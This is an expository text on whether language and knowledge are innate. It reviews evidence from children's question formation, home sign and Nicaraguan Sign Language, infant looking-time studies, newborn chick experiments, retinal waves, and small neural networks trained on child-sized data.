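Children may also avoid the predicted mistake for the simpler reason that it would make them say "that watching" or "who smoking", pairs of words they almost never hear. Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, note that simple neural networks can avoid the mistake by using surface patterns like these. In their own experiments, children occasionally made the mistake, and at the age of six or seven they still got only about 65 per cent of these questions right. Children clearly don't adopt the first-verb rule as a general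 policy, but they take years to master the correct one, and they hear a great deal of speech in that time.

### How often the deciding sentences occur

For the third step, Chomsky claimed that a person might go through much or all of life without meeting the relevant evidence, but he gave no counts. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, looked for examples and found them quickly. In a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, the first-verb rule would get the fifteenth question wrong, as well as several more in the first 500. They included questions that begin with words such as "where" and "how", because these also move an auxiliary. In one recorded session, adults asked a two-year-old called Nina three such questions, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?", in which the first-verb rule would have moved "was" instead of "is".

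Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many such questions a child hears. They reckoned that even a child from a home with little conversation hears 10 million words by the age of three. At four words an utterance, that makes 2.5 million utterances, of which about 750,000 are questions. If 1 per cent of these are deciding questions, the child hears 7,500 of them.

Legate and Yang objected that newspapers are a poor guide to what toddlers hear, and that the session with Nina had more deciding questions than any of the other 55. They searched all 56 sessions and those of another child, Adam. The 66,871 adult sentences included no deciding yes/no questions and only 18 deciding "where" and "what" questions. They doubted that all 18 should count, since a child might understand "What's that you're drawing?" without moving anything. The psychologist Brian MacWhinney searched about three million utterances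 addressed to children and found only one deciding yes/no question.

Chomsky was therefore nearly right about yes/no questions. Many children probably reach the age of three without hearing one that decides between the rules. Other questions that decide between them are also rare, but at a rate of 18 in 66,871, a child who hears 2.5 million utterances by the age of three will hear about 670 of them. Pullum and Scholz had asked whether 750 would be enough if their own estimate proved ten times too high.

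Legate and Yang tried to answer this by comparing the question rule with another choice that children settle at about the same age. Children learning English leave out subjects, as in "want cookie", until they are about three. Many linguists think they learn to include subjects from sentences such as "There's a man outside", where "there" fills the place of a subject without referring to anything. Legate and Yang found 140 of these in 11,214 sentences, or 1.2 per cent. For Nina, deciding questions made up 0.03 per cent of all sentences, about a fortieth of that share. (The figure of 0.068 per cent in the article is a share of questions only.) Legate and Yang argue that if children learned both things from direct evidence, the amounts of evidence should be similar.

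The comparison assumes that children have learned the question rule by the age of three. Legate and Yang take this age from the youngest child in Crain and Nakayama's experiment, where the younger children got most of the questions wrong. The comparison also assumes that children learn each rule separately, from sentences that bear directly on it. If evidence about other parts of the grammar can help them learn the question rule, counting only the deciding questions underestimates the evidence available to them.

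The linguist Robert Freidin noticed a problem that even plentiful examples would not solve. "Is the man who is tall happy?" shows that English speakers can move the main-clause auxiliary, but not that they can't move the first auxiliary in the sentence. A child might conclude that either is allowed. To rule out moving the first one, the child needs a bias against it or has to learn from the fact that nobody talks that way.

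### Infants and the word "one"

A second well-known example concerns "one", as in "I like this red ball and you like that one". Here "one" could stand for "ball" or for "red ball". Situations rarely show which is meant, because every red ball is also a ball.

Jeffrey Lidz, Sandra Waxman and Jennifer Freedman tested 18-month-old infants on this in 2003. The infants saw a yellow bottle and heard "Look! A yellow bottle." Then they saw two bottles, one yellow and one blue. Infants who heard only "What do you see now?" looked longer at the blue bottle, presumably because it was new. Those who heard "Do you see another one?" looked longer at the yellow bottle, as if "one" meant "yellow bottle". The researchers also found that, in recorded speech to children, only about 1 in 400 uses of "one" made clear that the word stood for more than a noun. They concluded that infants must already expect "one"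 to replace a phrase.

Critics replied that the infants may not have used grammar. Someone who shows an infant a yellow bottle and asks for "another one" probably wants another thing like the first, and the infant could guess this from the situation. Pullum and Scholz had also questioned how rare the useful evidence is, since a child can often tell what a speaker means without the situation proving it. In Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Lady Bracknell can't remember a general's Christian name but has no doubt he had one. Here "one" must mean "Christian name" and not just "name", because she knows his surname.

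Terry Regier and Susanne Gahl (2004) showed how a learner could use missing evidence in this case. If "one" meant only "bottle", adults who had just mentioned a yellow bottle would sometimes use "another one" for a blue bottle. If half the other bottles in the house are yellow, the chance that ten uses in a row would all refer to yellow ones is 1 in 1,024. A learner who notices this coincidence has good reason to prefer the narrower meaning, although no single use ruled out the wider one. The same reasoning applies to Freidin's problem. The learner has to consider both possibilities and keep rough track of frequencies, but doesn't need to know anything about "one" beforehand.

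### Children who add structure to what they receive

Some children have far less input than Nina or Adam. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow has studied deaf children whose hearing parents did not sign but tried to teach them to speak. The children could not hear enough to learn speech, and they made up their own gestures, known as home signs.

In 1998 Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared four such children in the United States with four in Taiwan. Both groups joined gestures into strings in a consistent order. To ask for or comment on a snack, a child would typically point at the food and then make a gesture for eating. The children also combined several ideas in one string. Each group's gestures were more like the other group's than like those of the children's own mothers, who gestured mainly to accompany their speech. In later work, Goldin-Meadow and Dea Hunsicker found that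 one American child, David, combined a point at an object with a gesture for its kind, roughly "that bird", and used the pair in the same places in a sentence as a single gesture. This is a simple case of treating several signs as one unit, which the main-clause rule requires.

A child who only copied would not produce any of this, but home sign does not grow into a full language. The strings are mostly short, and the families share only a few gestures. Dedre Gentner and colleagues (2013) found that young home signers in Turkey had no gestures for relations such as "on" and "under", and did worse than hearing children on a task that required matching positions in two boxes. The study of adult home signers in Nicaragua showed that people without number words also have trouble matching larger sets exactly.

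Nicaragua also provides the best evidence about what a community adds. Deaf people there had little contact with one another until the late 1970s, when a school in Managua began to bring them together. The teachers had little success teaching spoken Spanish, but the pupils communicated by gesture in the playground and on the bus. They created a new language out of their home signs, and younger children then learned it from older ones.

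Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) compared three groups of signers who had joined the community at different times. They asked each person to retell a cartoon in which a cat swallows a bowling ball and rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured as they spoke showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, and the first group of signers mostly did too. Signers from the second and third groups usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Signers can recombine these separate signs to describe other events.

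The younger signers had therefore learned from people who rarely divided events this way, yet they did it much more often themselves. The older signers, who were adults by then, did not catch up. Senghas and Marie Coppola had earlier studied how signers used space to show who did what to whom, and found that those who started youngest led the change. Adults in the first group were also slower to develop ways of talking about thoughts. Jennie Pyers and Senghas (2009) found that these adults did worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do, and improved as they learned more signs for thinking and knowing.

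All this is good evidence that children have biases that make their language more orderly than their input, but it does not show that the biases are specific to language. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues (2008) asked speakers of English, Spanish, Turkish and Chinese to describe events using only their hands. They usually put the person acting first, then the object, then the action, whatever the word order of their own language. They used the same order when they rebuilt an event from pictures without trying to communicate. The order that home signers prefer may therefore reflect how people think about events in general.

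Passing a language from one learner to the next can also give it structure. Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith (2008) taught adults random words for 27 pictures of moving coloured shapes, then taught each person's answers to the next. When the researchers made sure different pictures kept different names, the words developed parts for shape, colour and movement within ten rounds. No learner had set out to improve the language. But these adults already spoke a language with reusable parts, so the experiment can't show what children without such a language would do.

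### Learning phrase structure from ordinary speech

Empiricists have to explain how a child with only general abilities could come to prefer structure-dependent rules. Babies are good at noticing patterns. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport (1996) played eight-month-olds two minutes of made-up speech without pauses. Syllables within a "word" always followed one another, while syllables on either side of a word boundary did so only a third of the time. Afterwards the babies could distinguish the words from other sequences. Saffran and colleagues later found the same ability with musical tones, so it isn't specific to speech. Still, tracking which syllables go together is much easier than working out how phrases fit inside phrases.

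Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, asked whether an ideal learner could discover from ordinary speech that sentences consist of nested phrases. They gave the learner two kinds of grammar to compare. Some described a sentence as a sequence of words, while others built it from phrases that could contain other phrases. The learner could represent both kinds and had no built-in preference for either. It judged them by Bayes' rule:

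P(grammar | speech) ∝ P(speech | grammar) × P(grammar).

The last term gives shorter grammars a higher starting probability. A grammar with phrases can be shorter because it describes noun phrases once and reuses that description for subjects, for objects and after prepositions. A purely sequential grammar has to repeat the description each time. Suppose the description takes 50 symbols, each taking four bits. A grammar that contains it three times is 400 bits longer than one that contains it once, so its starting probability is lower by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰.

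The middle term penalises a grammar for allowing sentences that never occur. If one grammar allows 1,000 equally likely patterns, and a second allows those and 1,000 more, the first gives each of its patterns twice the probability that the second does. After 100 sentences that fit both, the evidence favours the first by 2¹⁰⁰ to one.

The speech came from recordings of adults talking to Adam, the boy in whose transcripts Legate and Yang found no deciding yes/no question. Perfors and colleagues replaced each word with its category, such as noun or auxiliary, which left about 2,300 different sentence patterns. Given only the few most common patterns, the learner selected a sequential grammar, but on the fuller data it selected one with nested phrases. That grammar accepted questions like "Can eagles that are alive fly?", although the data contained none.

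Evidence about one part of a language can therefore help with another. The learner adopted phrases because they best explained thousands of ordinary sentences, which let it handle a type of question it had never encountered. Legate and Yang's count may therefore be correct without showing that the input is too poor.

Chomsky and his colleagues replied that the model does not explain why people's grammatical rules refer to phrases. A speaker could know that sentences consist of phrases and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary. Perfors and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that they did not set out to explain the question rule itself. Their learner also had important help, since it received words already sorted into categories and chose among grammars that the researchers had largely prepared. Other researchers have since built learners that construct their own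 grammars from general operations, but a child also has to work out categories and meanings from noisy speech in a limited time.

Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery (2020) suggest a more direct route in *Teaching the unlearnable*. Children hear many questions like "Is the crocodile eating?" and learn a pattern with a slot for a thing. They also learn phrases like "the crocodile who's hot", which refer to things, so they can put one in the slot and get "Is the crocodile who's hot eating?" No auxiliary has to move, so the first-verb rule never arises.

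To test this, Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery trained 122 children aged four to six over five days. All the children practised simple questions. Half also practised phrases like "the bird who's sad", and the other half phrases like "the sad bird". The two groups did about equally well overall on new questions with relative clauses, though the first group added fewer extra auxiliaries and did better on the first question. The researchers concede that the test largely failed, because many of the children already knew how to form these questions. Their proposal explains how a child might learn to form them, but nobody has yet shown that children do it this way.

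### Whether the bias is specific to language

Everyone in this dispute accepts that children bring some bias to language. Pullum and Scholz call it a platitude that people have a predisposition that frogs and spiders lack. They think the real issue is whether a full description of that predisposition would include particular facts about human languages. Perfors and colleagues also separate the question of whether learners have a bias from the question of whether it includes such facts. Their learner has a strong bias toward compact descriptions and can represent nested structure, but it has no built-in specification that language has such structure.

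People use nested structure outside language too. A plan to cook dinner contains a plan to make the sauce, which contains a plan to chop the onions. A child could therefore apply a general ability to handle nesting to sentences. The proposal about slots also depends on this ability, because putting a whole phrase where a single word could go is already structure-dependent. Whoever is right about questions, a learner that could handle only flat sequences would probably not learn much English.

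Chomsky's best argument for a bias specific to language is that people have no difficulty with order elsewhere, such as when they pick out the leftmost light in a row. If children had only general abilities, one might expect some of them to try moving the first auxiliary, which is easy to find. An empiricist can answer that children use sentences to convey meaning. "The man who is tall" picks out one man, and a rule that breaks up the phrase also breaks up the description of him. In a third experiment, Crain and Nakayama tried to rule out one explanation of this type, and concluded that children's question rule does not depend on the semantic properties of the noun phrase. That counts against the idea that children start with a rule about people or objects and extend it later, but it does not exclude the simpler idea that children keep together words that jointly refer to something.

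It is also unclear how much innate knowledge of grammar would help. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014), in *Child language acquisition*, reviewed five areas of grammar, including structure dependence, and concluded that the innate knowledge linguists propose would not make the child's task easier. A child born knowing that rules apply to phrases would still have to find out which English words form phrases, which is much of the work.

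Evidence about children's behaviour often fits both views. For example, children tend to make inconsistent language more regular, as the younger signers in Nicaragua did. Children may have a general tendency to exaggerate whatever pattern is most common. Alternatively, as Perkins and Hunter (2026) model it, they may expect a strict grammar underneath the language around them and treat the exceptions as noise. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases where their predictions differ.

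The evidence from children thus supports step 4 of Chomsky's argument much better than step 5. Step 5 is also hard to test on children alone, because researchers cannot remove a child's innate structure to see what the child would learn without it. Neural networks allow a more direct test, since researchers can train one with no built-in grammar on as much speech as a child hears and see which question rule it learns.

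## What infants and newborn animals can do before much experience

Researchers can also look for innate structure by testing babies who have had little time to learn, or by controlling everything a newborn animal sees. If a skill appears before any relevant experience, something else must have produced it. Psychologists who study infants have drawn up one of the most detailed lists of what might be innate.

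### Core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that people begin life with several separate systems for understanding particular subjects, which she calls core knowledge. *Core knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) lists systems for objects, actions, number and space, with a possible fifth for social partners. Spelke's later *Precis of What Babies Know* lists at least six, covering places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry, and argues that these systems explain how children in very different cultures learn so much with so little explicit teaching.

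Evidence for each system comes from simple experiments. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys, and then swapped the toys. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the same toy, as if they had expected the person to keep the same goal. Fei Xu and Spelke found in 2000 that infants of that age could tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. Linda Hermer and Spelke (1994) hid a toy in the corner of a rectangular room while a toddler watched, then turned the toddler around to disorient them. The toddlers searched the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite about equally often. The shape of the room alone doesn't distinguish these two corners, and the toddlers did no better when one wall was bright blue.

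Infants' knowledge also has gaps. Spelke (2013) writes that infants expect objects to persist and to move on contact, but have no consistent expectations about shadows or piles of sand. Babies see shadows every day, so one might expect a purely general learner to learn something about them. An empiricist can also explain the gap, because babies touch and hold objects as well as seeing them, which gives them far more to learn from.

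### What a baby's looking can show

Babies younger than about nine months will not lift a cloth to get at a toy, and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded from this that they do not understand that hidden objects still exist. But lifting the cloth and reaching for the toy requires combining two actions, and young babies are bad at combining actions of any kind. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test that required only looking. Babies lose interest in a scene they have watched many times, and usually look longer at something new or surprising.

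In the experiment, 21 infants watched a screen that lay flat, swung up and over through a half-circle like a drawbridge, and swung back. When they had grown used to this, the experimenters put a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose until it hid the box, stopped against it after 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, it went on through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished, and then returned to reveal the box in its old place. (The experimenters used a one-way mirror to switch the infants' view to a second, identical screen with no box behind it.)

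The infants had already watched the screen move through a full half-circle many times. If they had forgotten the hidden box, they should have looked longer at the shorter movement, which was new to them. Instead, they looked longer at the full half-circle, which the box should have made impossible. To check that infants did not simply prefer the bigger movement, Baillargeon and colleagues ran a control experiment with the box beside the screen and out of its way. The results supported their conclusion that the infants remembered the box and expected it to stop the screen.

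Longer looking shows that infants can tell two events apart, but not why they look longer at one of them. Infants who are still taking in a scene sometimes prefer what is familiar, and the impossible event contained the familiar movement. In 2000 Richard Bogartz, Jeanne Shinskey and Thomas Schilling varied which movement infants saw first. They could explain the results by preferences for familiar and new movements, without assuming that the infants knew anything about a hidden box. The original control is somewhat at odds with this explanation, because a general preference for the familiar movement should have appeared there too.

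Babies' actions also do not always match what their looking suggests they know. Spelke (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, acknowledges that young infants typically fail to search for hidden objects even when they can perform the necessary action, and that this challenges her view. Their knowledge may be too weak to guide their actions, or looking longer may not require knowledge.

Some well-known findings about infants have not been replicated. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that struggled to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up and a hinderer pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* describes an attempt by 37 laboratories to repeat this, with usable results from 567 infants aged about five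 to ten months. Of those who saw the helper and the hinderer, 49 per cent chose the helper, about the rate expected by chance.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a study from 2026, did find a preference. It used a scene with a ball instead of a hill and measured looking instead of reaching, which may be more sensitive. Because of these differences, its result does not confirm the original one, and these babies had almost a year of experience. The failed replication counts against one claim about social evaluation and does not affect the findings about objects and number, though it does show how little one can conclude from a dozen infants.

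Even a perfectly reliable looking-time experiment would not show where an infant's knowledge came from. If a baby is awake for about nine hours a day, the average infant in the drawbridge experiment had already been awake for almost 1,500 hours, and had seen things disappear behind other things throughout that time.

### Chicks that have never seen anything

Nobody can ethically raise a baby in a controlled environment from birth, and newborn babies sit through only a few trials. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* gives these as the main reasons for studying chicks instead. A chick can walk on its first day, so it can show a preference by approaching something. It also imprints, becoming attached to an object it sees early in life and trying to stay near it.

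In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005), Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato hatched 765 chicks in total darkness. They put each chick in a runway with a screen at either end and timed how long it stayed near each screen over six minutes. Each screen showed 13 moving dots. In the walking hen and walking cat displays, the dots marked points on the body of a filmed animal. In the rigid display, the dots from one frame of the hen turned together like a solid object, and in the random display they moved in arbitrary directions. The scrambled display kept each dot's movement from the walking hen but shifted the dots' positions, so that people could no longer see a hen.

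| Displays | Chicks | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Walking hen or rigid | 95 | Walking hen |
| Walking hen or random | 95 | Walking hen |
| Walking hen or scrambled hen | 95 | None |
| Scrambled hen or rigid | 100 | Scrambled hen |
| Scrambled hen or random | 95 | Scrambled hen |
| Walking cat or rigid | 95 | Walking cat |
| Walking cat or random | 95 | Walking cat |
| Walking cat or walking hen | 95 | None |

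These chicks had never seen anything before, so they cannot have learned the preference by looking. The preference is very general, since they liked a cat, a predator, as much as a hen. Vallortigara and colleagues think chicks are drawn to movement in which some points stay a fixed distance apart while others do not, as in a body with moving limbs. In nature, the first such thing a chick meets is usually its mother, and it then learns what she in particular looks like through imprinting. So a small built-in cue guides what the chick learns about, as in Ullman's program for recognising hands.

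Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, showed inexperienced chicks pairs of hens made of moving dots. Female chicks preferred hens facing each other to hens back to back, while males had no preference.

In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* (2013), Justin Wood studied what chicks can learn from a single object. He hatched 35 chicks in darkness, and each spent its first week alone in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, he showed each chick this object from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, with an unfamiliar object on the opposite wall. Pandey, Lee and colleagues later gave neural networks a simulated version of the chicks' experience. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural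 networks* (2024), they report that the chicks recognised their object from all 12 ranges, even when the new view was less like what they had seen, point by point, than the unfamiliar object was.

A single object can still provide a lot of data. This one turned back and forth every six seconds, or about 14,000 times a day, and the chick saw it from different angles while walking around. But in other experiments, three images of an object at angles 15 degrees apart were enough. The kind of experience also matters. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* compares 11 chicks raised with solid-looking objects and 12 raised with line drawings, and concludes that chicks need experience with surface features to develop object recognition.

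### Chicks in a world with the wrong physics

Animals must learn something about an object to recognise it, but they could in principle know that hidden objects still exist before any learning. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks for four days with one virtual object that was never hidden. From the fifth day, the object sometimes went behind one of two screens while the chick watched. All eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object during the next minute. In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it off to one side, and seven of the eight still chose correctly.

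In a second experiment, four chicks grew up watching an object go behind one screen and always come out from behind the other. They saw this thousands of times and never saw the object come out from behind the same screen. Another four saw only the normal event. In tests, all eight spent more time near the screen where the object had disappeared. The first group did not act on the rule that hidden objects switch places, even though it had held every time they watched.

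Wood and colleagues infer that, before hatching, chicks develop a strong inductive bias towards lasting objects. Each world had only four chicks, so the consistency of the results matters more than the numbers. A less generous explanation is that chicks go to where they last saw their object and are slow to learn to do anything else. This fits the second experiment as well as object permanence does. It fits the harder version of the first experiment less well, because the chicks last saw the object in the middle. However, they might have followed the screen that moved.

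Wood and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped about, instead of moving smoothly, were worse at finding hidden objects. A chick therefore seems to need to see some ordinary movement for its expectation about hidden objects to develop or persist.

### How far a chick can stand in for a child

Chickens are precocial: they can walk and feed themselves soon after hatching. A chick that took months to work out which moving thing was its mother would probably die, so natural selection strongly favored chicks that could see well from the start. A human baby can't move around on its own, and adults look after it for years while it learns. One could therefore accept the findings about chicks and still think that babies start with much less.

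Pandey and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because bird and mammal brains have corresponding circuits for processing sensory information, with similar cell types, connections and active genes. The main difference is that mammals arrange these circuits in layers and birds in clusters. The similarities make it plausible that the two kinds of brain could develop similar biases, but don't show that they did. More direct evidence comes from a 2008 study by Francesca Simion, Lucia Regolin and Hermann Bulf, in which two-day-old babies, who would have had little or no chance to see hens, looked longer at the walking hen made of dots than at a random display.

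The two species may also differ in how they learn. Human infants easily learn which items tend to follow one another in a sequence. An earlier study had reported the same ability in chicks, but Wood and colleagues (2019) found no sign of it when they fixed their analysis in advance and measured the chicks automatically. The chick studies show that an animal's brain can be ready to recognise and track objects with almost no visual experience. They are much weaker evidence about what a human baby starts with, and no evidence about language or mathematics.

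### Two-month-olds in a brain scanner

O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months of age*, looked for early knowledge in the brain. They scanned 130 awake babies, about two months old, while the babies watched pictures from 12 categories, including cats, trees, food and shopping carts, with three pictures per category. After removing scans with too much movement, the researchers had data from 101 babies at two months and from 44 scanned again at nine months.

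For each pair of pictures, the researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were. In a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise things, two pictures of cats produced more similar patterns than a cat and a tree did, even after the researchers allowed for similarities in size, colour, elongation and compactness. Patterns in this region also differed between living things and objects, weakly at two months and much more clearly at nine, though the pattern for a rubber duck grouped with those for living things. Studies that measure only where babies look do not find this distinction until about ten months of age.

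The categories appeared in averages over many pairs of babies. The average similarities were tiny and single pairs varied widely, so the study does not show that a particular two-month-old can recognise a cat. A region on the side of the brain, which responds to objects in adults, showed no sign of the categories at two or nine months.

The categories can't all be innate, because they include shopping carts, which evolution has not prepared anyone to recognize. But a baby could produce this result without ever having seen a cart, because a good general set of visual features would make three carts look more like one another than like a tree. O'Doherty and colleagues found that the babies' brain activity resembled the internal activity of a neural network trained on photographs more than that of an untrained one. So the features are of a kind that a learner can get from images, though that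 doesn't prove the babies got them that way.

At eight waking hours a day, a baby of this age has been awake for nearly 600 hours. O'Doherty and colleagues say they can't tell whether the babies learned the features in that time or were born with them. They suspect a mixture, partly because babies see so poorly at two months. Their own data may help settle the question, because they counted age from the due date and 29 of the 130 babies were born early. Those 29 had been seeing for longer than others of the same official age, so they should be ahead if experience builds the categories, unless early birth holds them back in other ways. The researchers plan to make this comparison in later work.

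### How fast infants learn, and how flexible the cortex is

Six hundred hours gives an infant a lot of time to learn. In Saffran, Aslin and Newport's experiment, eight-month-olds learned four made-up "words" in two minutes, hearing each one 45 times. The effect was small, less than a second of extra listening, and the experiment used the same kind of measure that critics of core knowledge distrust. But Natasha Kirkham, Jonathan Slemmer and Scott Johnson found similar learning in much younger infants, reporting in 2002 that two-month-olds notice which coloured shape tends to follow which. Infants that age have already been awake for more than 17,000 times as long as the two minutes the eight-month-olds spent listening.

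Surgical experiments on newborn ferrets suggest that much of the cortex is not fixed to one function at birth. Mriganka Sur and colleagues removed the normal input to the ferrets' hearing pathway, so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into it instead. In 2000 they reported that the part of the cortex that would have processed sound had developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does. In a second study that year, they trained ferrets with one rewired side to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light. When a light then reached only the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they had learned for a light.

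After surgery redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the hearing cortex, that area developed visual features similar to those in the visual cortex. A list of innate features stored in the visual cortex would not explain this. The result favours a general learning mechanism that takes its structure from its input. But the new maps were less orderly than normal ones, and the ferrets saw less sharply with them. The surgery also kept the nerve fibres in order, so neighbouring points in the eye still sent signals to roughly neighbouring places. A brain would need much more flexibility than the ferrets showed to cope with LeCun's thought experiment, in which a device scrambles the optic nerve.

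### Training signals from inside the body

The visual system starts to use signals from the eye before the animal sees anything. In many vertebrates, including chicks, cats and ferrets, cells in the developing retina fire spontaneously in bursts that spread from neighbour to neighbour. These retinal waves occur about once a minute. In living mice, the same pattern then passes through part of the brain, according to *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development*.

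Such waves could train the brain much as images do. Because a wave spreads gradually, cells close together in the retina fire at nearly the same time. If the brain strengthens connections between cells that fire together, neighbouring parts of the retina will end up connected to neighbouring parts of the brain. The two eyes usually produce their waves at different times, so the same rule would also separate the two eyes' inputs. Genes would only have to produce the waves and the learning rule, not specify each connection.

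The waves can resemble what an animal will later see. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow*, studied mice, whose eyes stay shut for about two weeks after birth. Shortly before the eyes open, the waves start to flow mostly in one direction, as a scene does when an animal moves forward through it. When the researchers disrupted this flow, cells in the midbrain developed abnormal responses to the direction of motion. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* found that mice without one early type of wave almost lost the retina's sensitivity to horizontal motion, whereas growing up without visual experience made little difference. That study did not establish how the waves have this effect, so it's still uncertain how often they work as training data.

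Whether this kind of wiring is innate depends on what "innate" means. Nativists would usually call it innate because every normal mouse develops it without learning it from the world. But the wiring may come from a general learning rule applied to a stream of examples, which is how empiricists think most knowledge arises. The usual test for innateness, whether an animal can do something when it first sees the world, cannot distinguish between these two accounts.

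Wood and colleagues suggest that chicks get their bias towards lasting objects from retinal waves. A retinal wave has an edge, holds together and moves along a continuous path, so a brain that learned from waves would have encountered thousands of object-like things before hatching. They also think that a critical period, after which the relevant connections stop changing, might explain why thousands of impossible events had so little effect. This is still speculation, because the waves have been shown to affect basic features of vision but not to produce an expectation about hidden objects. Researchers could test the idea by blocking the waves in unhatched chicks and seeing whether the chicks still searched behind the right screen after hatching.

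Engineers can pre-train neural networks on simulated retinal waves without knowing exactly what an animal gets from real ones. *ReWaRD* did this before using any real images. The networks developed features like those in the first visual area of the human cortex, and their performance improved about as much as it did with a leading pre-training method.

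## Neural networks trained on as much data as a child receives

Researchers can control exactly what a neural network starts with and what it takes in, which they can't do with a child. Many have therefore trained ordinary networks on about as much data as a child or a newborn animal receives, and tested what the networks learned.

If a network picks up a skill under these conditions, the skill requires no innate structure beyond what the network had. Children might still learn it differently or be born with it, since evolution can supply knowledge that a child could also have learned. A failure is harder to interpret, because a different network might have learned the skill, and so might the same one if it had a child's sights, sounds and interactions with people.

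None of these networks is a blank slate, because their layout and training rule favour some generalisations over others. In 2020 Tom McCoy and colleagues taught several kinds of network to turn statements into questions. All the training examples fitted both the first-verb rule and the main-clause rule, and the researchers then checked which rule each network applied to new sentences. Every design choice they varied affected the outcome, including some with no obvious connection to grammar. But only networks whose connections followed the phrases in each sentence reliably generalised as people do. Most networks trained on child-sized amounts of data have no such connections, and they start with general biases but no knowledge of any language or object.

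### Grammar from 10 or 100 million words

The best-known experiments of this type come from BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023. Teams train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. At the average rate in the Denver recordings, a child hears 10 million words in a little over two years and 100 million in about 22 years. The organisers provide a mixture of transcribed speech to children and other text, such as film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

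One of the main tests uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In 2023 the best of the organisers' own models got about 75 per cent right after training on 100 million words. The winning entry, ELC-BERT, got about 85 per cent with the same amount of text and about 80 per cent with 10 million words. Individual people agree with the test's answers about 89 per cent of the time. On the contest's overall score, which also covered other tasks, the winning design beat models trained on trillions of words.

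Most of the grammar in these tests can therefore be learned from as many words as a child hears, without any built-in grammar. The winning network's ten-point gain over the organisers' model came from its design and training, since both had the same amount of text. Part of the gain came from going through the text hundreds of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. Many teams presented simple material before difficult material, with little or no benefit.

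A contest also selects among learners, somewhat as evolution does. More than 30 entries competed in the first year, using designs that engineers had selected through years of trials with much larger bodies of text. The winner started with no knowledge of English, but it had general biases that people had found to suit language.

Models in later contests were also strong in grammar. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, got about 86 per cent of the sentence pairs right after training on 100 million words. On a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, it scored only about 58 per cent, and guessing would again score 50. That year's contest also had a track for models that learn from pictures and text together, but no entry beat the organisers' own models. In 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes through the data, and some entries still did better than earlier winners. They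 also let models learn from a larger model's feedback, which worked well. But the larger model had seen far more text than any child, so those results are weaker evidence about finite experience.

### Models trained on what individual children hear

Networks can also learn some grammar from ordinary household talk, which is less varied than the contest's mixture. In 2021 Philip Huebner and colleagues trained a small model called BabyBERTa on 5 million words of speech to children. On their own test of simple grammar, it did about as well as a standard model trained on roughly 6,000 times as many words.

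In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used the same test to find out how much a model can learn from one child's surroundings. They trained a separate model on the transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families whose young children had worn head cameras, and another model on all the transcripts together. The table gives results for one of their four model designs, averaged over five runs.

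| Training data | Tokens | Grammar | Word similarity | Inherited properties | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average | 142,000 | 55% | 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| One family, largest | 726,000 | 58% | 0.04 | 50% | 50% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67% | 0.15 | 51% | 50% |

The word-similarity score is the correlation between the model's ratings of how similar words are and people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The test of inherited properties checks, for instance, whether a model given the statement that a "wug" is a bird then rates it more likely that a wug has wings. Guessing would score 50 per cent on this test and on the grammar and world-knowledge tests.

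With more data, the networks' grammar clearly improved, their knowledge of meaning improved only slightly, and their world knowledge did not improve at all. But the amounts of data were small compared with what a child hears. At the Denver average, a child takes about two months to hear as much speech as the largest family's transcripts contain, and seven or eight months to hear as much as all 20 families' transcripts contain. These results are weak evidence about what several years of speech could teach.

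Feng and colleagues trained models on up to 200 million words of invented conversations between children and adults. The models' performance on meaning and world knowledge improved more with this material than with the real transcripts. However, GPT-4, a much larger model, wrote the conversations and presumably passed on some of what it had learned from a vast amount of text.

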